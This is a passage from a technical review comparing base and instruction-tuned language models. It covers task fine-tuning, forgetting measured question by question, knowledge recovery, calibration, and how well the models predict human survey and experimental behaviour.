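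Tk-Instruct also did worse on some kinds of task, which the average does not show. In the single-task runs, its best score was higher than the other model's on working out what a pronoun refers to (82.82 against 74.40) and turning structured data into sentences (59.06 against 52.84), but lower on judging whether a question is answerable (75.15 against 80.36) and writing titles (44.55 against 48.35).

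Gupta and colleagues report a much bigger loss on titles, about 23 points, for the models trained on all tasks together. This figure is doubtful because it relies on T5 scoring 67 on titles and 42 on a group of miscellaneous tasks, compared with 48 and 77 in the single-task runs. The scores appear to be under the wrong headings. If the columns are actually in alphabetical order, T5 scored 42 on titles and the loss disappears.

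Ma and Anand made a more recent, closely matched comparison using grid programs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B base and Instruct on the same 450 programs with one function and 100 programs that combine functions. They gave the base model the Instruct model's chat template so that the prompts would be identical.

The losses on held-out examples were close, at 0.185 for the base model and 0.166 for Instruct, but the Instruct model solved 9.8% of the two-function tasks within 16 attempts, compared with 6.6% for the base model. A small difference in loss can have this effect because it adds up over a program. If these are average losses per token, the difference of 0.019 comes to 0.57 over a 30-token program, and the Instruct model would give the reference program e^0.57 ≈ 1.8 times as much probability. On the first attempt, the Instruct model solved 1.70% of the tasks and the base model 1.05%, a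 ratio of 1.6.

The 3.2-point gap within 16 attempts is about 16 of the 500 test tasks, from one run of each model. Given how much the Qwen results varied between seeds, it could easily be chance. Ma and Anand also chose the learning rate on the Instruct model. They take the base model's similar loss at that rate as a sign that the same rate is best for both, but one run isn't enough to find the base model's best rate. The result suggests that the two models do about equally well, though Instruct may have an advantage.

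It also gives little evidence about tests that differ greatly from the training data. Both models solved less than 1% of tasks that needed longer programs than any in training.

Results are similar with reinforcement learning. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) describes training models to work out what a user wants and then write a suitable answer. The Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B generally did better than their base models, but by only about 2% on average. The Instruct versions learned faster early on, and the base models gradually closed most of the gap. *Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a scientific model, also reports a slight advantage to starting from an instruction-tuned model.

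### What could explain the different results?

#### Overlap with the instruction data

An instruction-tuned model may already have been trained on a very similar task. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) gives the example of natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Instruction tuning on one natural language inference dataset will probably help with others, so the paper considers a direct comparison of base and instruction-tuned models unfair.

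This comparison is reasonably fair for a developer choosing a starting model, because the instruction-tuned model they download already includes the extra training. That training makes it harder to measure whether instruction tuning loses information, because gains from the instruction data can outweigh any loss.

Overlap probably contributed to the results for Tk-Instruct, whose instruction data and test tasks came from the same collection. It is a less plausible explanation for the results of Cao and colleagues, since instruction data rarely include requests for the distribution of a country's opinions. Their control with random countries suggests a more general kind of overlap, in which the model has learned to take account of the details in a request.

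#### Prompt format

The format may matter as much as the subject. Suh and colleagues used plain question-and-answer text, and the base model did better. Cao and colleagues worded the task as a request, Ma and Anand used the chat template, and Gupta and colleagues gave instructions only to Tk-Instruct. In all three, the instruction-tuned model did better. The four studies differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that the format was responsible. They can't rule it out either, because none of them tried both formats on both models after fine-tuning. A developer can run that test fairly cheaply.

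#### The amount of task data

More data should make the starting model less important, and the results of Gupta and colleagues fit this. Tk-Instruct's lead over T5 fell from 2.80 points with 1,000 examples per task to 1.05 with all the examples. Tk-Instruct's longer prompts could also explain the shrinking lead, because a task definition helps less once the model has seen thousands of examples. The base models also gradually caught up under reinforcement learning, which is further evidence that an early lead need not last.

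However, task data can close the gap between the two models only on the kinds of questions the data cover. Suh and colleagues trained their chat model on 70,000 examples from Pew surveys, and it still trailed the base model by 0.027 on the General Social Survey. More Pew questions might not have helped. Finding out would require training both versions on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 70,000 examples and testing them on both surveys. Suh and colleagues varied the amount of data only for base models, and Cao and colleagues used a single amount.

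#### One right answer or a distribution

In the Flan-T5, Tk-Instruct and Llama 3.1 results, instruction-tuned models did better on tasks with one right answer. Cao and colleagues' Instruct model also won on a task whose target was a distribution. One would expect base models to do better when the target is a range of opinions, because instruction data mostly train models to give one good answer, and the released chat models in both survey studies were bad at spreading their probability across answers.

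The format of the training target can matter more than the starting model. Suh and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B again on the same questions and groups, but gave it only the most popular answer instead of the share of people choosing each one. Its distance was 0.163 on OpinionQA and 0.178 on SubPOP-Eval, compared with 0.106 and 0.121 when it trained on the full distribution. The increase of 0.057 on each test was about twice the chat model's largest deficit after fine-tuning. Starting from a base model therefore won't prevent this loss of accuracy if the task data teach the model to favor the majority answer.

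#### Distance from the training data

The gap on the General Social Survey is the best reason in these studies to suspect that a chat model can lose something that task fine-tuning does not restore. Cao and colleagues' Instruct model had a smaller lead on new questions, which fits this suspicion, but the pattern is faint and the model was still ahead.

Researchers could narrow down the cause with little computation by adjusting each model's confidence on the General Social Survey. For each model, they would use a few of the questions to choose a single power, raise all of its probabilities to that power, and rescale them to sum to 1 for each question. If this closed the gap on the remaining questions, the fine-tuned chat model had only been overconfident or underconfident on an unfamiliar survey. If the gap remained, the chat model either had less information about what these groups think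 or had not learned to apply that information to questions with different wording.

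## Does instruction tuning erase facts or only hide them?

A better prompt or a little retraining can recover much of what an instruction-tuned model seems to have forgotten, but some of it stays lost, particularly after many passes over the same instruction data. The amount lost is hard to measure because several published figures don't separate lost knowledge from the effects of lucky guesses, unfamiliar prompts and correct answers that the scoring program failed to recognise.

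### Counting question by question

A model's average score can stay the same while it loses some facts and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Suppose a base model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and its instruction-tuned version also answers 70, but 12 of those are new and 12 of the old ones are gone. A task that depends on the 12 lost facts will suffer.

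They therefore compare the answers to each question before and after a training stage. Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before and wrongly after. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that it answered wrongly before and correctly after. The change in accuracy is the difference between them:

a_post − a_pre = BT − F

Most tests of knowledge are multiple-choice, so some answers change through luck alone. If two models know nothing and guess independently on yes/no questions, the first is right half the time and the second is wrong on half of those questions, which gives a forgetting rate of 25% with nothing to forget. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random:

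1. If the model's accuracy is a, it answers a share 1 − a of the questions wrongly, and every wrong answer is a failed guess.
2. For each lucky guess there are on average k − 1 failed ones, so lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions.
3. An answer goes from right to wrong by chance when the model guessed luckily before training and answers wrongly after it. If these events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

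F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

They subtract F_chance from F and set any negative result to zero. If accuracy on four-option questions drops from 80% to 70%, lucky guesses made up 0.2/3 = 0.067 of the questions beforehand, and F_chance is 0.067 × 0.3 = 0.02. The formula therefore reduces raw forgetting from 10% to 8%, although Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example. The correction for backward transfer is the same size.

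The correction may well be too small. It assumes that the model is no more likely to later get a question wrong if it had to guess the first time, but a model that didn't know a fact before instruction tuning often still doesn't know it afterwards. If the model in the example still knew none of the answers it had guessed, and guessed again at random, three quarters of its lucky guesses would turn into errors. Subtracting these errors (0.067 × 0.75 = 0.05) would cut the forgetting from 10% to 5%. But a model that tends to repeat its earlier guesses will produce fewer chance changes.

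Running the same model twice would show how much noise remains after the correction. The study's closest substitute is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that changed little with further reinforcement learning. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer was 1.4%, so the noise is probably small for strong models. It may be larger for weaker models, which guess more often.

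The severity of the loss also depends on how much the model knew to begin with. Under the same assumptions, the share of answers it truly knew is (k × a_pre − 1)/(k − 1), or 73% for a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions. A 7-point loss is much milder for that model than for one that knew only 30% of the answers.

### Results for nearly 30 pairs of models

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table gives a selection of their corrected results, as percentages of all questions:

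| Training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
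| | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call the forgetting from instruction tuning low to moderate. Llama 3.1 8B lost about a tenth of the answers but gained slightly more than that, so its accuracy barely changed. Larger Qwen models forgot somewhat less than small ones.

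The losses were greatest in the culture and knowledge categories. Llama lost 25.3% of the answers in culture and gained 3.9%. In knowledge it lost 20.6% and gained 10.8%. In mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. The base model truly knew only 30.5% of the mathematics answers, so the 7.3% loss was about a quarter of what it knew.

The category names make the losses sound broader than they are. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and understanding short stories, neither of which depends much on stored facts. The liberal arts category, which covers 19 subjects such as history, law and geography, is a better test of factual knowledge. In that category, Qwen2.5 7B lost 6.6% of the answers and gained 5.7%, and Llama lost 7.6% and gained 9.8%.

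Some of the changes also come from differences in the prompts. Harmon and colleagues gave base models solved examples to teach them the answer format, but gave instruction-tuned models instructions without examples. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that makes up most of the mathematics category, the base models also answered without writing out their reasoning, while the instruction-tuned models reasoned step by step. That reasoning may account for much of the instruction-tuned models' gains in mathematics.

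Another of their tests shows how much the prompt can matter. They took base models and versions with continued pretraining on code, and gave both the same chat-style prompt without examples. The code models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Such a model might answer a question about a president and then write a program, with the answer somewhere inside it. Most of this forgetting disappeared when the prompt included solved examples.

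#### Reasoning training from the two starting points

Reasoning training teaches a model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning of the same base models, it generally caused similar forgetting and more backward transfer. The main exception was Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct, which lost 21.4% of the answers and gained 6.7%. This model often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages, so its score is a poor measure of the facts it retained.

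Instruction-tuned models that were further trained on only a little reasoning data changed less. With more data, the results varied widely. OpenMath2, which was trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of the answers, and two models trained on code lost 14.9% and 17.7%. Models trained on a broader mixture mostly did better. Narrow training may have erased more facts, but it also made some models worse at following the multiple-choice format. For example, when the options were numbers, one family of code models kept replying with the number instead of the letter.

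These results don't show which starting model will forget less, because the models that started from base versions and those that started from instruction-tuned ones were also trained on different data. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results with large datasets. They also tried averaging the weights from before and after training, a method related to scaling down the instruction-tuning update, but it did not reliably reduce forgetting.

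### Facts recalled from lists

Guessing helps a model much less when it has to rank the right answer first among 100 candidates. Wu and colleagues used this version of their list test on 35 base models and 14 fine-tuned ones. The test covered 20,000 facts and 50 kinds of relation, from birth dates to record labels, with 50 examples in each list.

The tuned version scored lower than its base model in 12 of 13 comparisons. These are some of the results:

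| Base model | Base score | Tuned version | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74.1% | Chat | 71.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.6% | Chat | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | Instruct | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | OpenHermes 2.5 | 75.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9% | Instruct | 51.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.2% | Nous Hermes 2, supervised | 83.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.2% | Nous Hermes 2, preference-trained | 81.7% |

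The two tuned versions of Mistral 7B scored 4 and 15 points below the same base model, so the size of the drop depends on the particular training and is hard to predict from the label "instruction-tuned" alone.

Wu and colleagues also measured how far the facts known to each base model and its tuned version overlap. The figures make more sense as the share of the base model's facts that the tuned version keeps than as the paper describes them, which is the share of the tuned model's facts that the base model also knows. The paper's description can hardly be right, because the overlap for Gemma 7B is 56%, while the base model knows 75% of all the facts. It would be strange if the base model knew a smaller share of the facts its tuned version knows than of the facts overall.

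On that reading, the tuned Gemma lost about 33 of every 100 facts tested and gained 9, and Llama 2 7B Chat lost about 14 and gained 11. These are rough estimates, because the overlap is an average over relations. Still, the three-point drop for Llama 2 7B is probably the net result of much larger losses and gains.

This knowledge may still be in the weights. Uniform sharpening can't explain the drop when the answers are single tokens, because raising all the probabilities to the same power doesn't change which answer comes first. But a tuned model may fail to work out which fact should follow each name in a list. Wu and colleagues give an example of this in a base model. Given "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", Llama 2 7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. Given four laureates with their birth years, it correctly continued with 1939, which suggests that the birth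 year was stored in the weights and that the model had misinterpreted the shorter list.

### Retraining on ordinary text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether briefly returning to pretraining would bring back the lost answers. They trained Llama 2 7B and 13B for ten epochs, or passes, on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses, and then for one epoch on about 40,000 passages of web text, roughly as many tokens as one epoch of Alpaca. They chose passages that a Llama model could already predict easily, so that the retraining would restore the old style of text without teaching many new facts.

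Perplexity was measured on other web passages to check that the style had returned. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises as text becomes less familiar to the model. It rose throughout instruction tuning and returned to about the base model's level after retraining, no matter how long the tuning had lasted.

Retraining fully restored the lost answers only if the instruction tuning had been short. After up to about four epochs of tuning on Alpaca, the retrained 7B model matched or beat the base model on the question-answering benchmarks MMLU and ARC. After more epochs, retraining still improved its scores, but they stayed below the base model's. For the 13B model, this shortfall appeared after two epochs. Zhang and colleagues call the early, reversible losses "pseudo forgetting" and the later ones "actual forgetting".

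The losses that remained after retraining were small. The 7B model's MMLU scores, after tuning or retraining, all lay between roughly 41% and 47%. These losses may not have been permanent, since every model got just one epoch of retraining, whether it had been tuned on Alpaca for one epoch or ten. Longer retraining might have recovered more of the knowledge, which would mean that tuning had only made it harder to recover.

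The early result also needs a control. Some retrained models beat the original base model, perhaps because instruction tuning had made their knowledge easier to use, or because they had learned something useful from the web passages. Training the untouched base model on the same passages would distinguish between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

They suspect the later losses come from overconfidence and memorisation. As tuning went on, the models spread their probability over fewer answers and reproduced more of the Alpaca data exactly, and some of that data remained memorised after the retraining. Both trends accompanied the forgetting, but the experiment doesn't show that either caused it.

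It is also unclear how well ten epochs of Alpaca represent a released model. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained their models for three epochs, which would fall within the reversible phase for Llama 2 7B and just outside it for the 13B model. Hassid and colleagues describe modern post-training as using vastly more data, though the data is more varied and the model may see each example fewer times.

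#### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Ghosh and colleagues examined where instruction tuning changes a response. They had a tuned model write a response, gave the base model the text before each token, and checked how highly the base model ranked that token. After tuning with LoRA, the two models mostly agreed, and most differences were in the first 5% of each sentence. After full fine-tuning, the differences were greater and continued through the whole sentence.

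The agreement suggests that the LoRA models drew most of their answers from what they had learned in pretraining. They also gave more factual answers. In one comparison, LoRA on 1,000 examples beat full fine-tuning on 326,000. More data made little difference to the LoRA models.

Ghosh and colleagues traced many of the fully tuned models' errors to the instruction data. Some answers contained wrong details taken from training examples on similar subjects. Others imitated the long, thorough style of those examples and were padded with fabricated material. In the second case, the model may still have all the facts it had before tuning. One such model began with a correct answer and then added false details, while a model trained on shortened versions of the same training responses gave brief answers with fewer errors.

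This comparison has the same weakness as some of those between base and instruction-tuned models. Ghosh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 0.00002 for instruction tuning. A lower rate might have done less damage to the fully tuned models. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat also scored higher than all the models that Ghosh and colleagues tuned, so their results may reflect the open datasets of the time more than instruction tuning in general.

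### Choosing the wrong task

Llama's answer about Grünberg illustrates a more general explanation of forgetting. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for. As Harmon and colleagues summarise the paper, fine-tuning skews this inference and leaves the underlying abilities in place. One can write the idea as a sum over possible tasks t:

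p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

The first factor is the probability that prompt x calls for task t, and the second is the probability of answer y if it does. Fine-tuning could lower the probability of a correct answer by changing either factor.

Suppose a base model assigns a 90% probability that a list calls for birth years and a 10% probability that it calls for prize years, and gives the correct year a probability of 0.8 in each case. For Grünberg, 1939 gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 2007 gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If instruction tuning changes the task probabilities to 40% and 60%, 1939 falls to 0.32 and 2007 rises to 0.48. The model now wrongly answers with his prize year instead of his birth year, although its knowledge of birth years hasn't changed.

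If this is what happened, a clearer prompt should recover the answer, and task fine-tuning should fix the problem quickly, because thousands of examples of the same task soon make clear which task to perform. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the chat model's disadvantage on familiar survey questions disappeared quickly, which fits this explanation. The remaining gap on the General Social Survey fits it less well, since the fine-tuned chat model had already seen about 70,000 prompts of the same kind, though the new survey's wording may have made the task less clear.

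Some of the evidence comes from models fine-tuned on one task and tested on others. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, trained checkpoints of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on 6,000 examples of a single task. Training on classification made the checkpoints 61.4% worse on average at generation tasks, such as writing summaries, while training on generation left their classification performance about the same.

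A model trained to answer with a label might respond to an article with a label, even if it could still write a summary. Sun and Dredze's test doesn't prove this, because a loss of writing ability would also have lowered the scores. Training on writing tasks didn't harm classification, but this is weak evidence that the model retained what it had learned, because the base model was guessing on the classification tasks and had little ability to lose.

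They also found that the prompt format could change how much knowledge a fine-tuned model appeared to have. Llama 3 8B did about equally well with the format used in training and with a written instruction, but worse when the prompt gave only the raw input and output of each example. For OLMo, matching the training format mattered most at early pretraining checkpoints. With more pretraining, the model did better with a written instruction not used in fine-tuning.

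The same idea lies behind Zheng and colleagues' term "spurious forgetting", but it may not explain every loss. It fits the early losses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment well, because a little ordinary text reversed them without obviously supplying the answers. It fits the later losses less well, because the models still scored lower after regaining their familiarity with ordinary text.

### Why comparisons of released models disagree

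Without solved examples in the prompt, Munjal and colleagues found much larger gaps on GSM8K than those in the retraining experiment. The widest was for Llama 3 70B, which solved 90.82% of the problems as a base model and 58.15% after instruction tuning. With eight examples, the scores were 95.37% and 91.51%. A few examples can hardly teach a model school mathematics, so the instruction-tuned model must already have been able to solve most of these problems.

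One reason for the gap is that the two models' attempts were generated differently. Each model had 20 tries at a problem and passed if any of them was right. The base model began each try with a different token, so all 20 tries differed. The instruction-tuned model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.05, which amounts to raising each token's probability to the 20th power and rescaling. If the two most likely tokens start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model picks the first about 3,300 times as often as the second, because (0.6/0.4)²⁰ ≈ 3,300.

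The instruction-tuned model was therefore likely to write nearly the same solution 20 times. A model that solves a problem in 30% of independent tries has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.7²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 tries, but the chance stays at 30% if all 20 tries are copies of one another.

The answer formats differed too. The instruction-tuned model had to put its reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format. The base model could write freely, and a second, smaller language model then picked out its answer. A correct solution in the wrong format could count against the instruction-tuned model but not against the base model. Solved examples in the prompt would help with formatting, which may partly explain why they closed most of the gap.

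On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base model outperformed the instruction-tuned model in six of eight pairs when the prompt had no solved examples. With one example, the base version of Llama 3 70B still scored higher, at 61.60% against 42.50%. Instruction tuning may have damaged medical knowledge, but the base model again had the advantage of more varied attempts.

Some of the MedCalc figures may also be wrong. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which is very unlikely for two different models and suggests a copying error. These two models have the largest gaps between base and instruction-tuned versions in the comparison without examples.

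Which model scores higher can depend on the program that grades the answers. On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points above the instruction-tuned version with one grader and 0.8 points above it with another. For Kimi K2, switching graders changed which version scored higher. One of the graders marked a correct fraction wrong because the model had used a different command to typeset it.

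Instruction tuning made little difference overall on a benchmark closer to the survey task, improving results for some models and worsening them for others. The benchmark, from *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), uses ten large datasets, including the General Social Survey, to test whether models know how income, health, drug use and political views vary across the American population.

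The wording of the question made more difference. In one version, the prompt asks whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and the estimate is calculated from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". If the model gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, the estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03) = 25%. Plečko and colleagues average the results over different orders of the options, which reduces the effect of a preference for one letter. The other version asks for the probability directly and offers ranges such as 0–5%.

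The scale runs from 0, which is no better than a simple rule such as giving every answer an equal share, to 100, which is indistinguishable from the real data. For questions that depend on one characteristic, such as age, the best models averaged 22 when asked about a person and 41 when asked for the probability. This gain came from changing the question, without changing any weights.

Such low scores also limit how well the benchmark can measure forgetting. If a base model's estimates are barely better than equal shares, instruction tuning has little measurable knowledge to destroy. The tuned model could then do much worse on the few distributions the base model did know, while the average over all tasks barely changed.

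## What happens to the model's probabilities and range of answers?

Post-training usually makes a model's token probabilities less accurate predictors of how people behave and of how often the model is right. It also makes repeated attempts at the same problem more alike. Some of the lost information can still be recovered in other ways, such as by asking the model to write out percentages. Few experiments have tested how much of the rest task fine-tuning restores.

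### Tasks that need more than the likeliest answer

For a question with one right answer, a developer may care only about which answer the model ranks first. A model that predicts survey responses also has to predict how common the less popular answers are, and a forecasting model has to give each event the right probability. When a program can check the answers, as with code that must pass a test, a developer can sample 50 attempts and keep one that works, but this helps only if the attempts differ.

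A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this on free-text answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

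The loss used in pretraining helps to explain the difference. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions where A is right 60% of the time and B is right otherwise. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining rarely leaves such easy improvements unmade. Reinforcement learning often rewards something else. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that picks A with probability q earns on average

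0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q = 1, so the reward favours a model that always answers A.

Developers often limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model under such a penalty has the probabilities

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model splits its probability evenly between two answers, one answer earns 1 point more, and β is 0.5, the new odds are e² = 7.4 to 1, or 88% against 12%. The raters' mild preference has become a near-certainty. Anyone who knew the rewards could undo the change, but a developer who downloads the model normally doesn't know them.

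### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict behaviour in psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-201, has 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each record is a transcript of one person's session. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to show whether the word exists. The model receives the instructions and the person's earlier responses, and its score is the negative log-likelihood it assigns to the person's next response.

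To compare a base model with its post-trained version, they used Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread:

d = (mean loss after post-training − mean loss before) / standard deviation of the losses

They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results, which gave 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that had also learned to process images. All three kinds therefore predicted people worse than their base models did. By the usual rule of thumb, even a d of 0.2 is small. If both sets of losses followed bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the post-trained model was higher than one from the base model 53% of the time. But the base model predicted people better in almost every pair.

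The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The prompt format is an unlikely cause. Binz and colleagues left out the chat template because even the models trained with one did better without it.

#### Is it only sharpening?

An overconfident model has a high loss whenever someone chooses the option it rated less likely, so sharpening could produce this result without any change in the model's information about people. To check, Binz and colleagues counted how often people chose the model's top-ranked option. Uniform sharpening wouldn't affect this count, but the count was lower for the post-trained models.

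This rules out uniform sharpening as the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models lost knowledge about people. Accuracy would also fall if the models favoured one answer letter, as the Llama 2 chat model did in the SubPOP experiment, and fine-tuning can correct that preference. It would also fall if the models tended to give the correct answer where people typically make a mistake. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language, and people make many systematic mistakes in reasoning.

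Games provide better evidence for this second tendency. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. Base models still won about five times as many comparisons as post-trained models when both got the same plain prompt, and also when both got the chat template.

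The post-trained models were better at predicting one-off decisions. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even for bargaining, they won the first-round comparisons 61 to 32, but they lost 82 to 4 on later rounds, when people could respond to how the other side had treated them. In the games played once, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. People's actual choices in these games followed it fairly closely.

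Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the relevant knowledge and changes which behaviour the model expresses, because general forgetting would have made the predictions worse everywhere. However, post-training could have damaged the models' knowledge of grudges and reputations but not of textbook games. Fine-tuning both versions on a few of the longer games would test this more directly.

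### Why another benchmark favours instruction tuning

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, reached a seemingly opposite result. SimBench combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and asks models to predict how a group's answers were distributed. The error is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the prediction into the real distribution. The score compares this with the error of a predictor that gives every option an equal share:

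S = 100 × (1 − model's error / equal-shares error)

If a group's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, the equal-shares error is 0.367. A model that predicts 60%, 30% and 10% has an error of 0.1 and scores 73. (The benchmark itself divides by the average equal-shares error for the whole dataset.) Here are the scores of some of the models:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
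| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |

Instruction tuning lowered the scores of several small models and raised those of the large ones. Its effect also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement rose (correlation −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of 76% to 24% on a question with two options. On more evenly divided questions, the base models did better.

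#### How both results can hold

Psych-201 takes every model's predictions from its token probabilities. SimBench does this only for base models and prompts instruction-tuned models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%". When Hu and colleagues also used token probabilities for instruction-tuned models, all the ones they tested did much worse, and many did far worse than the equal-shares predictor. In both studies, then, an instruction-tuned model's token probabilities are a poor guide to people's behaviour. Large instruction-tuned models can evidently still describe a distribution that their token probabilities no longer match, as Cao and colleagues' Llama 3 Instruct did before fine-tuning.

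The tasks also differ. In SimBench, the model predicts how a group answered a single question, and often most of the group gave the same answer. In Psych-201, it predicts one person's next choice from a long record of their earlier ones.

SimBench read predictions from base and instruction-tuned models in different ways, which also complicates its explanation of the gain from instruction tuning. A statistical analysis divides the average gain of 4.72 points into two parts. Instruction tuning made the predictions less spread out, which lowered the score by 1.74 points, and its other effects raised the score by 6.46. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better instruction-following, but only the instruction-tuned models wrote out percentages, so the 6.46 points include any benefit of that method.

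Base models may also look accurate on divided questions just because they spread their answers evenly across the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. After averaging the results over different orders of the options, they found that the base models gave nearly equal shares to every option, whatever the question. Such answers will be roughly right when people are evenly divided, even if the model has learned nothing about them. Instruction-tuned models varied their answers more from question to question, but only the largest came clearly closer to the census figures.

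Part of the base models' advantage on SimBench's divided questions could therefore come from uninformed predictions that spread probability almost evenly across the options. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.21, barely better than giving every option an equal share. This explanation doesn't work for Psych-201, where the base models were also better at picking the option that a person chose.

### Centaur

Centaur is a model built to predict human choices. Its developers used rank-8 LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments and is a smaller predecessor of Psych-201 (Oh and Gobet, 2026, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*).

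On new tasks from Psych-201, Centaur's training improved its predictions by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), more than twice the average harm from instruction tuning. Further training therefore doesn't have to make a base model worse at predicting people. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.54, above its base model but well below Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Centaur did better as disagreement rose, like a base model, whereas the Instruct model did worse.

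However, good predictions don't guarantee realistic behaviour. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through they swap. A person who notices will switch machines once and then stay. A program that always predicts the person's previous choice will be right on almost every turn, because it is given each real choice before making the next prediction. But if the program plays the game itself, it never switches, because it keeps repeating its own previous choice.

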